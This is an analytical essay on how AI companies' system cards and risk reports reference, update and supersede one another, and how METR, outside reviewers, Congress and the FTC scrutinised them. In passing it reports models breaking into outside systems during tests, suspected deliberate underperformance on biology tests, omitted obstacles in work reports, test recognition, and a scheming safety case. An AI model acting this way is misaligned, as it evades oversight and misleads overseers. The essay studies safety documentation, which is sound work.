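Anthropic kept the label "very low" through at least one increase in risk before changing it. In April, the company acknowledged the increase by adding the qualification "higher than for previous models" rather than by changing the rating. Without numbers, a reader can't tell how large the increase was. If "very low" meant anything below one in a thousand, for example, the risk could have risen 500-fold, from one in a million to one in two thousand, without a change of label.

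Anthropic may also have slightly changed what it rates. The Opus 5 card refers to "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned models substantially enable, and the Fable 5.1 card refers to "catastrophic harm". The company probably means the same danger by both. But if the second phrase sets a higher bar for harm, the two ratings aren't on the same scale, and the increase between them is larger than it looks.

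The Fable 5.1 summary lists the rating as "low", changed from "very low", but the summary in an early copy of the Fable 5 card already has "low". The 25 June changelog and the body of the Fable 5 card clear up the discrepancy.

Anthropic released Opus 5 nine days after the August report's coverage date and three weeks before the report came out. The report did not promise to cover Opus 5, whose own system card gave a rating of "very low". The uncertainty behind the report's new rating applies to Anthropic's models in general, so it almost certainly applies to Opus 5 too, but readers have to infer this. Anthropic could have avoided this by adding a short, dated note on any model it had released since the coverage date.

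### The Opus 5 card on its own

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 is very informative on its own. Unless otherwise noted, its results come from the final snapshot with safeguards on. The section on automated research notes that its tests used an earlier snapshot, which Anthropic considered representative. These details meet some of the conditions set out earlier for a sound reference, and a system card is a natural place for them.

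The section on biological weapons is the closest to being self-contained. For tests relevant to known weapons, it gives the score Anthropic would consider notable and the score Opus 5 achieved. On two long virology tasks, the notable score was 0.80, and Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.59, compared with 0.221 for human experts and 0.56 for Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore treats Opus 5 as able to help people who have basic training make known weapons, and applies the matching safeguards.

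Anthropic argues that Opus 5 is below the threshold for new kinds of weapon because it is less capable than Mythos 5, which had not crossed it. Anthropic ran no uplift trials and had no experts probe the model, on the grounds that Opus 5 doesn't push the frontier. But Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and sometimes slightly better, so the claim that it is less capable must rest on other evidence.

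In one small experiment, a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a campaign to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 tried twice, at different settings. It produced 17 unranked designs in one attempt, after giving up on distinguishing the two targets, and nothing in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

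This evidence is thin because it comes from three runs, only one of them by Mythos 5, and Anthropic notes that it hasn't repeated the experiment at scale. Better prompting or a little more training might also fix the fault fairly easily, which would remove the main difference between the two models. Readers can raise these doubts only because the card describes the experiment. If Anthropic had written that "additional evidence" showed Opus 5 to be weaker and cited an internal report, the argument would have looked much stronger than it is.

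The three-page section on misalignment instead compares Opus 5 with Fable 5. It sums up what is new about Opus 5 and concludes that the model isn't more capable overall than Fable 5 and doesn't appear to have more worrying tendencies. A later chapter of about 40 pages has the supporting tests. If that comparison holds, Opus 5 poses no more risk than Fable 5, but the card relies on the Fable 5 card and the Mythos Preview update to show that Fable 5's risk was very low in the first place.

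Following those references takes some persistence, since the four documents from the February Risk Report to the Opus 5 card total about 670 pages. A reader who knows where to look needs perhaps 100 pages plus the relevant part of the Fable 5 card. But the Opus 5 card refers in places to "our most recent Risk Report" without naming the month. In July that meant the February report, but someone reading the card today could easily take it to mean the August one unless they check the link.

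The card also links to the Fable 5 card inconsistently. Its automated research section links to a particular file, and its misalignment section links to a web page that, according to Bike4Mind, redirects to the published copy. If Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 card again, the two links could lead to different texts.

A more serious problem appears only in the last document in the chain. Anthropic's April update left out routes to harm that depend on use outside the company, because Mythos Preview wasn't on general release. Opus 5 is on general release. The August Risk Report has eight routes, up from six in the April update. The two new ones, undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments, both involve outside use.

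The Opus 5 card cites the April update as the baseline for its rating without mentioning that the April analysis covered only internal use. The Fable 5 card, which the Opus 5 card also cites, concerns a model on general release and may well fill the gap, but a reader has to open it to find out. A safety case for a chat app with web search would have the same kind of mismatch if it cited an uplift trial run without web search. One sentence in the Opus 5 card could have stated the limit and said where Anthropic had assessed other uses.

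The April update also describes observations that could change its assessment. The Opus 5 card's section on misalignment doesn't repeat them, so readers couldn't tell from the card which events would undermine the rating, or whether the cybersecurity incidents Anthropic disclosed mattered.

Defenders of references can point out that the comparison with Fable 5 still held after the August change. If Opus 5 was no riskier than Fable 5 in July, reassessing Fable 5's risk doesn't alter that. The card went out of date because it also copied the conclusion that the risk was "very low". If it had said only that Opus 5 added nothing to the risk in a named and dated report, it would still be accurate, but less useful to readers who wanted to know how large that risk was.

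Anthropic could have copied the whole argument into the Opus 5 card. Adding the 59 pages of the April update would have brought the card to about 250 pages, still fewer than the Fable 5 card. But Anthropic would have had to do the same for each model, and the August report would then have left several long copies of a superseded argument in circulation. A one-page summary of the argument, with its date and limits, would have given readers most of the benefit.

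Anyone who saved the Opus 5 card on 25 July has a copy with a rating of "very low", no changelog, and no sign that the rating lasted only three weeks. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to amend old cards when a Risk Report changes a rating. Rewriting a card would erase the record of what the company believed at release, but a dated note on the first page would preserve that record and warn later readers. Anthropic already adds such notes for much smaller matters. Six days after releasing Opus 4.8, it added a changelog to that model's card to correct the token limit in one capability test.

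## OpenAI's addenda and Google DeepMind's companion reports

OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie their safety documents to releases, so readers don't have to combine system cards with a periodic report, as they do for Anthropic. OpenAI puts most of its evidence about a release in one long system card, which it later amends or extends. Google publishes a short model card and, for some models, a much longer safety report alongside it.

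### OpenAI's internal reports

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its safety framework for severe risks. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the latest published version. It tracks three capability areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research).

Under this version, OpenAI writes two kinds of report before deciding whether to deploy a model. Capabilities Reports cover what the model can do, and Safeguards Reports describe the protections and assess how well they work. The Decoder, a technology site, reported that OpenAI planned to publish both with each new model. System cards in the GPT-6 line cover both subjects. For example, the card discussed in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a section on each area of capability, followed by a section on safeguards.

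A system card comes out at the end of an internal process. In November, OpenAI described three stages (research, internal use and external use) and said that a model needs a safety review to move from one to the next. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Some risk arises well before external use. GPT-6 Astra was so good at hacking that the framework required safeguards even for internal use, so OpenAI encrypted the model's snapshots, monitored its work and paused any work that didn't comply. The public read about these safeguards in the system card on the day of release.

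eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a cybersecurity test. The safety overview in the GPT-6 Astra card, published two weeks later, cites "our Preparedness Framework" without a version number, so later readers may look up the wrong version.

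### One full card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) explains its main finding clearly enough that readers can understand it without the framework. Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which the card describes as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The card also states that OpenAI tested difficult requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) without its production safeguards, but kept the protections for users under 18 on when running the tests for that group.

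The card relies on older documents for some methods. Its automated tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Astra withstood 99.79 per cent of these attacks, up from 96.23 per cent, so the share that succeeded fell by a factor of about 18. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them, so readers can't compare Astra with earlier models on those tests.

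Comparisons with older models need more care. OpenAI warns that the card's scores for these models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90 on a test at its launch in July, a later version of Sol scored 93, and Astra scores 94. The Astra card would show a gain of 1 point, while a reader who compared the two launch cards would find a gain of 4. Testing both models again on the same test is fairer, but "GPT-5.6 Sol" may then refer to different systems in the July and September cards, and the phrase "latest versions" doesn't identify the snapshot OpenAI used.

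The card opens with a dated change log. Its six entries as of 29 September show two ways of handling a superseded result. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had misconfigured the original tests. The wrong scores had been public for 19 days. The entry gives the reason for the correction but not the old scores, so readers can't tell from it how large the error was. When OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests the same day, it added a note to the main text and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. The second method is better because anyone who had cited the original results can still find them. Anthropic went further in its June correction to the Fable 5 card, quoting both the old and the new wording.

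Another entry records that OpenAI removed a chart "to reduce confusion". The chart compared how often models reason about how OpenAI will grade or monitor them. Removing it may well have made the section clearer, but anyone who relied on the chart now needs an archived copy.

OpenAI also publishes the card's opening overview as a separate page, which ends by referring readers to the full system card. The overview inside the card ends with the same sentence, so it refers readers to the document they already have open, a harmless result of copying the text.

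### Later documents in the same line

OpenAI has extended the Astra card as well as correcting it. On 22 September it added an appendix on two sibling models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added one on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Documenting dots separately makes sense because they are a new product, and an always-on agent could create risks that a chat app doesn't. But OpenAI kept everything under one title, so an early September copy of the "GPT-6 Astra System Card" and an October copy cover different products.

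GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, have their own card. According to Zvi, it repeats the basic structure of the GPT-6 Astra card and includes a new decision for each area of capability. Both models are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to be High for self-improvement. The card describes the safeguards and internal controls again instead of referring readers to the September card.

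It also includes outside results that disagree with OpenAI's own. In biology, OpenAI's tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. Another evaluator, SecureBio, found both gains and losses. Most readers would have missed this disagreement if OpenAI had only mentioned the outside tests and linked to the reports. Zvi suspects that the model recognised some tests and deliberately underperformed. If so, OpenAI's low scores are weak evidence that the biological risk hasn't grown.

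The new card's summary says both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though they more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Readers need the Astra card to judge whether that is reassuring, but that card now has two sets of alignment results, from before and after the September update, and the summary doesn't specify which one it uses. The summary also says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, so similar scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour than they were in September.

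A week after that release, OpenAI put a version of GPT-6.2 made for everyday conversation into ChatGPT. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* describes the safety information that came with it.

- It repeats the ratings, which are the same as those of GPT-6.2 Astra, and gives some new test results. The model refused slightly more harmless requests, and on harmful requests that combine text and images it did better than GPT-6 Sol, apart from a small drop on extremism.
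- It refers to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol for the safeguards on biology, cybersecurity, alignment and distillation (training another model on this one's answers).
- Its statement that the safeguards match leaves open whether they work equally well on a model with different training. An attack that failed against Astra might succeed here.

The text identifies the model as the 23 November version, which is more precise than most references in these documents. If OpenAI changes the model in January, readers will at least know that the ratings came from an earlier version.

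OpenAI's references to earlier documents used to be less specific. *Update to GPT‑5 System Card*, which introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, calls the safety measures "largely the same" as those in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards, but doesn't specify in that passage which measures differ. It's also unclear which document the "GPT-5.1 System Card" is, because OpenAI's safety page, in a copy kept by the tracking site ConductAtlas, lists both an addendum for the ordinary GPT-5.1 models and a separate card for a coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It also lists an addendum to the GPT-5.2 document for another coding model. Someone who started with that addendum might have to read three older documents to find out how OpenAI protects the model.

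### Releases without a card

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, telling Fortune that it was "not a frontier model". That may have justified a short report, but it is also a claim about the model's capabilities, and readers had no safety report to check it against. Under the EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" rule, a signatory would now have to justify a comparable claim in writing.

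On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model had kept the same name and had no new system card. OpenAI later acknowledged that its checks before release had included no specific test for flattery. A system card based on those checks would therefore have missed the problem too, although a list of what OpenAI had tested might have led an outsider to ask about it.

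In May 2025, OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page where it could share results after a model's launch. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* lists its four sections: harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations, and whether a model follows instructions from the right source. None measured flattery. Because such a page shows current results, a safety case that cites it needs a dated copy.

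OpenAI now documents its releases more closely, with the appendices, change log and dated ChatGPT version described above. Each of these is tied to a named product or a revision of the card. A new system prompt or filter added between releases under the same name could still go unrecorded in any card, as the GPT-4o update did.

### Google's short card and long report

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's first Gemini 4 model on 30 September and said it was "rolling out soon". The model card followed on 13 October. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* compares the 14-page card with the separate 217-page safety and security report.

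The card covers training, benchmarks, intended uses and known limitations. It reports that the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, "satisfied required launch thresholds". It also summarises the assessment of severe risks and states that Google couldn't rule out several dangerous capabilities, but readers have to open the report to find out why and on what grounds Google still released the model.

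Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is much closer to a safety case. Its twelve pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons go from a threat model through tests and outside testing to a conclusion. One section covers whether the model recognised that it was being tested or underperformed on purpose. The loss-of-control assessment has separate sections for its scope and key assumptions, so reviewers can find both easily.

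The standard comes from a third document, the Frontier Safety Framework, which sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added lower "tracked capability levels" to its page on the framework. Frontierrisk welcomes them in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* because they trigger an assessment and safeguards before a risk becomes severe. Google could not rule out that Argon, without its safeguards, was approaching the first critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as a tracked level for stealth.

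The report is 217 pages long but still omits information readers would want. Zvi complains that he often couldn't tell what a score meant and that Google keeps its safeguards vague to protect trade secrets. He also noticed that the report compares Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and suspects that Google picked whichever made Argon look better. The clearest example is the test for flattery. Readers can see this pattern only when the comparisons are side by side, so they would miss it if a single comparison were copied into another document.

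*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a blog post published on the same day as the card, presented Google's approach to Argon's safety and security. A short account of a long report can mislead if it gives only half of a result. As an invented example, suppose a change in training cuts the shortcuts a model mentions in its reasoning from 20 per cent of tasks to 10, but raises those it takes without mentioning them from 10 per cent to 30. A summary that gave only the first result would present a failure as an improvement.

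Google was already publishing its model cards and safety reports separately before Gemini 4. It published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* in November 2025, and the documentation for the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, relied on both that report and the Gemini 3 Pro card. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the safety policies and gives some safety scores only as changes from that model. A 2-point improvement could be from 97 to 99 or from 60 to 62, so readers need the older card to find the actual score. If that card also reported only changes, they would need an even earlier one.

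### The late Gemini 2.5 Pro card

Google's practice in 2025 was much worse. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

A short card followed later in April. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called it meagre and worrisome. According to Fortune, Google replied that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston objected that Google might then stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as models adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

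The rule also depended on what Google counted as a family and when it considered the family released. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, Google promised the next technical report after the "2.5 series" became generally available, but a few lines later called the model the next iteration in the "Gemini 2.0 series". The model was still officially a preview, although people had been using it since March. The technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, about twelve weeks after the launch.

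Publishing one report per model family makes sense, since related models share much of their training and many of their safeguards. The approach works if Google publishes the report first and then shows, for each other model in the family, that the differences don't matter, but in 2025 it published the report last.

### Four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks

After Argon, Google announced Carbon in late October, and Hydrogen and Neon in November. Argon has its own safety report. It is unclear whether the other three do. Google's statements about the safeguards of two of them refer back to a related model.

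Carbon builds on Argon's safety and security framework, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). Google first gave Carbon to a small group of cyber defenders. It also published new evidence that no attacks succeeded against Carbon in an outside test of prompt injection, compared with 0.7 per cent against Argon, and that alerts about serious misbehaviour during coding work fell by almost 80 per cent. But Carbon is also better than its predecessors at finding security flaws and assessing whether attackers could exploit them. Google couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching a critical level for cyberattacks, so it can't use Argon's assessment to show that Carbon is below that level. Carbon's safeguards also need new tests because they have to contain a more capable model.

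The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Neon keeps "Carbon-level protections". Elbalad's *ثورة في عالم البرمجة .. جوجل تكشف عن Gemini 4 Neon* quotes benchmark scores from Neon's model card. A reader who wants to know how Google assessed the protections may have to go from Neon to Carbon and from Carbon to Argon, the model that Neon replaced. Google also planned a version for trusted defenders, called Neon for cyber. Bankston was worried about this kind of specialised model, and a document about "Neon" should specify which version it covers.

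*Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen AI model* (Kumari, 2026) describes Hydrogen as a faster model for everyday work that can also run as a team of agents directed by Carbon. A safety report on Hydrogen or Carbon alone wouldn't cover that arrangement. An agent might refuse a harmful task but carry out a harmless-looking part of it assigned by another agent.

Google has signed the EU Code, so the AI Office may have a fuller report on each of these models than the public does.

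### Answers for the two companies

Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, gives only one date for each card, under the heading "Published or updated date", which makes it hard to tell whether a card has changed. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025, but the list doesn't show that Google had published a card in April and updated it in May. The list includes Argon but not Carbon, and its newest entry is from 5 November. The cover of the Argon safety report gives only a month, so a revision made in the same month could have the same date as the original.

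| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Can a reader reach a verdict from one document? | Largely, from a full card such as GPT-6 Astra's, though the framework sets the standard. Not from the GPT-5.2 update or the text on GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT | Largely, from the Argon safety report, with the same reservation. Not from the 14-page card |
| Do references identify a version and a snapshot? | Rarely. Cards cite one another by name, and scores for older models may come from later versions. The ChatGPT text does date its own model | Rarely. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card names the older card but no version of it, and Google describes Neon's protections by comparison with Carbon |
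| Does the company mark superseded text? | Partly. The Astra card has a dated change log, but the entry on the HealthBench correction omits the old scores | Partly. Cards have an update date, but the public list doesn't show what changed or whether there were earlier versions |

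## How outside readers have used these documents

Outside experts have reviewed a few of these documents in detail, and most of the reviewers needed evidence from other sources before they could reach a conclusion. Members of Congress, federal investigators and journalists have also followed up on what AI companies disclosed.

### METR and the survey of 16 employees

In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic rated the risk that AI could automate research and development as very low for Claude Opus 4.6, arguing that the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic's models had saturated most of the relevant tests, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

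METR reviewed the section and had to combine three sources to work out what the survey had found. The Risk Report says none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. The Opus 4.6 system card says five of the 16 had first given a different answer, and Anthropic had then followed up with them. METR learned from private correspondence that one of those five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

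The questionnaire, which was also private, asked employees how likely it was that Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as anything below 50 per cent, so the result would have looked just as unanimous if all 16 had put the chance at 40 per cent. METR also thought the wording could have nudged people towards low answers, since the survey's title named the danger level being assessed and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

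METR also found a gap in the reasoning. AI could dramatically speed up research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. A survey about replacing researchers wouldn't detect that speedup.

On 8 May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen nothing else. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic couldn't have had the evidence from public use when it released the model. METR's agreement therefore supports the conclusion as of May, but not the argument Anthropic made in February.

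Anthropic's earlier report rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) also agreed with that rating but called several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR's documents record no formal reply from Anthropic to the May review, but they describe two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, one about the missing answer and one adding "modest" to the description of the survey. METR therefore published one review of the report as it stood and another of the report as it would read after the corrections, and recommended the first. Someone who compared the second review with the February text would find no objection to a sentence that METR had called inaccurate. Reviews, like safety cases, need to identify the version they cover.

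The review also illustrates a weakness in Anthropic's redaction rules, which require outside review only for a "significantly redacted" report. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any redactions in this section, but the section relied heavily on private evidence that Anthropic had summarised or left out.

METR had unusually good access, but not full independence. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, although it made no redactions, and METR wants to limit this right to redactions in future. For the earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, but METR still had to take many of the company's claims on good faith. METR also warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

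### METR inside Anthropic

The gap METR found in May turned out to matter. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR very tentatively attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's researchers were using the models mostly as assistants, so research had sped up without full automation.

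Using Anthropic's capability index, METR put the acceleration at 1.9 times, while the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. The figures differ because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Both can be correct, but a reader with only the card would have underestimated how fast Anthropic was progressing.

The public can't check METR's figure very well either. METR said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence it considered most useful, so readers had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Those are serious reasons to withhold the details from the public, but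 Anthropic could still show them to a second reviewer.

A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card stating that internal use of the model did not double the pace of its AI research. Zvi disputed this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, using METR's report and the card's numbers. The card put the estimated speedup at 1.88 times, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeat calculations gave 2 or more. The next day, Anthropic updated the filing for its planned share offering to say that, contrary to the system card, it had met its policy's threshold for AI research, because the threshold also covers acceleration that the company expects.

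Zvi goes further and argues that current models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought so too. That is less certain, because the August Risk Report described the threshold as a doubling attributable to AI, so other causes of faster progress don't count. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, an overall rate of 1.88 means that AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7. The upper end of METR's range would still put that figure well above 2, so Zvi is right that Anthropic couldn't rule out that the threshold had been crossed.

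### Six reviewers and Google DeepMind's safety case

The six outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro worked mostly from public documents. The safety case has two branches, and its conclusion depends on both. The first is the claim that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The second is the claim, based on test results, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

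*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how the review team applied Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the case, until no credible doubt could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, produced its own description of the system, and identified four ways a model used inside Google could cause harm. Finally, the reviewers wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case is not good enough to justify deployment. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft at the end.

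The reviewers had to look beyond the safety case. It doesn't define "severe harm", and another Google DeepMind paper leaves it to society to decide which harms are severe, so the reviewers adopted their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They also read the company's safety framework and the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card to find out what decision the case was meant to support, but still couldn't tell. The records that safety engineers would expect, such as a hazard assessment and the safety requirements based on it, weren't public, if they existed.

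Some of the most useful findings came from checking the support for individual claims. In two places, the reviewers found that a label made a premise look better supported than it was. Google DeepMind labelled the claim about situational awareness as expert consensus and cited two sources, but the reviewers found that these supported only a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. Another premise, that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, was labelled as supported by "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither, only a short analogy with how companies supervise employees.

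The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples to the premise about workplace oversight. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight is a weak counterexample because its loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike is a good one because ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change from doing enormous damage, even though nobody there was being stealthy.

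The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims, such as the claim that the model doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. The safety case also couldn't rule out that the model had underperformed on purpose.

The reviewers reached these findings by trying to show that the system was unsafe, an approach that helps to counter an author's optimism but isn't neutral. They applied the standard for a deployment decision to a document that may have been research. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-developed Assurance 2.0, so the review is not an independent test of that method. The reviewers also praised Google DeepMind for publishing the case and called it unusually explicit about its structure and some of its own weaknesses.

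Speed is the bigger obstacle to repeating the exercise. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months for a single round of comments. Their paper is dated April 2026, about 13 months after Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. Google announced four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, so a review at that pace would have finished after all four announcements. They suggest that closer contact could have saved time by letting them reject the case early and ask for the missing information before doing more work.

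When evidence has to stay private, they recommend that developers say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted reviewers see it. Readers would then at least know which step they were taking on trust.

### Comparing one card with another

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a Norwegian research centre's comparison of that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed the documents rather than the models, which Anthropic had shut down worldwide at the time after a US export-control order.

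Outside readers found worrying results in the card beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic reported there that, in tests by the AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injection and handling self-harm risks. Anthropic had disclosed all of this, so the complaint is about emphasis. Simula's summary has a similar flaw, because it omits the rates behind "seven times". A rise from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent would call for a different response than a rise from 10 to 70 per cent.

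Simula also noticed that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. An omission like this is hard to spot in a single card, even one that seems complete, because the reader has to know what earlier cards contained. Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did. Simula found similar safety regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and it considers them an industry-wide problem.

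Outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because these depended on Anthropic's internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Copying more of the test report into the card wouldn't make these results reproducible.

In the same card, Anthropic wrote that it had limited the model's usefulness for building competing frontier models and that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Willison, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credits Jonathon Ready with highlighting this safeguard. Customers could hardly have learned of it except through the 319-page card or someone who had read it. Anthropic changed how the safeguard worked and updated the description on 11 June, two days after release. The changelog gives no reason, so it isn't clear whether outside criticism influenced the change.

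Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, including their data, computing power, risk assessments and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers revised the indicators in between. A point shows that a company disclosed something, not that the information is correct or supports a safety claim. Companies can also earn points for information spread over many documents, so a high score doesn't mean a reader could follow the argument in any one of them.

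### Reading only what changed

Zvi has reviewed so many of these cards that he now concentrates on what has changed. In September, he explained in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that the cards had become frequent enough for this approach. Two months later, he dismissed the training section of the Mythos 5.2 card in one sentence because it didn't differ meaningfully from earlier versions.

This is a sensible way to read a 200-page document that comes out every few weeks, but a reader can miss important news in a section that looks familiar. For example, Zvi passed quickly over the discussion of filters in the August Risk Report because most of it repeated earlier reports. The report's most serious lapse was in that discussion. He found it, but a less careful reader could have skipped it.

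Anthropic now writes part of the card in the same way. The misalignment section for Mythos 5.2 goes through the numbered claims in the August Risk Report and describes what the new model changes. Anthropic acknowledges that better covert abilities weaken some of the supporting claims, but treats the conclusions as intact. Zvi likes the format and tentatively agrees with the "low" rating, but he worries that Anthropic could dismiss each small change as unimportant and keep repeating an argument that no longer holds.

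Anthropic reported that a METR staff member had found new weaknesses in its monitoring, but none as severe as those the company already knew about. Zvi, a practised reader, at first misread this as good news. While he was editing, Claude Opus pointed out that it meant Anthropic already knew of more severe weaknesses.

### Congress, the Federal Trade Commission and the press

Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic on 10 August about incidents where its models broke into outside systems during tests. Anthropic replied two weeks later. In a second letter, dated 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and asked again for the logs. He also asked which models and what period the company's review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and how often a model in internal use had acted outside its permitted environment.

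Anthropic published its second Risk Report between the two letters, but the September letter cites only the company's reply and a news post. Casar was asking about particular incidents, so he mostly needed evidence from the time rather than another assessment of overall risk. Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" without the logs. He also asked Anthropic to publish an incident report as detailed as OpenAI's, with a full timeline, follow-up experiment results and METR's complete findings.

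In mid-October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* included the agency's confirmation. The subpoenas covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, some marketing materials. An investigator with all of this material could compare a company's public claims about its safeguards with its internal records, which neither Simula nor the Google DeepMind reviewers could do. The FTC hasn't said whether it is making this comparison with system cards or Risk Reports.

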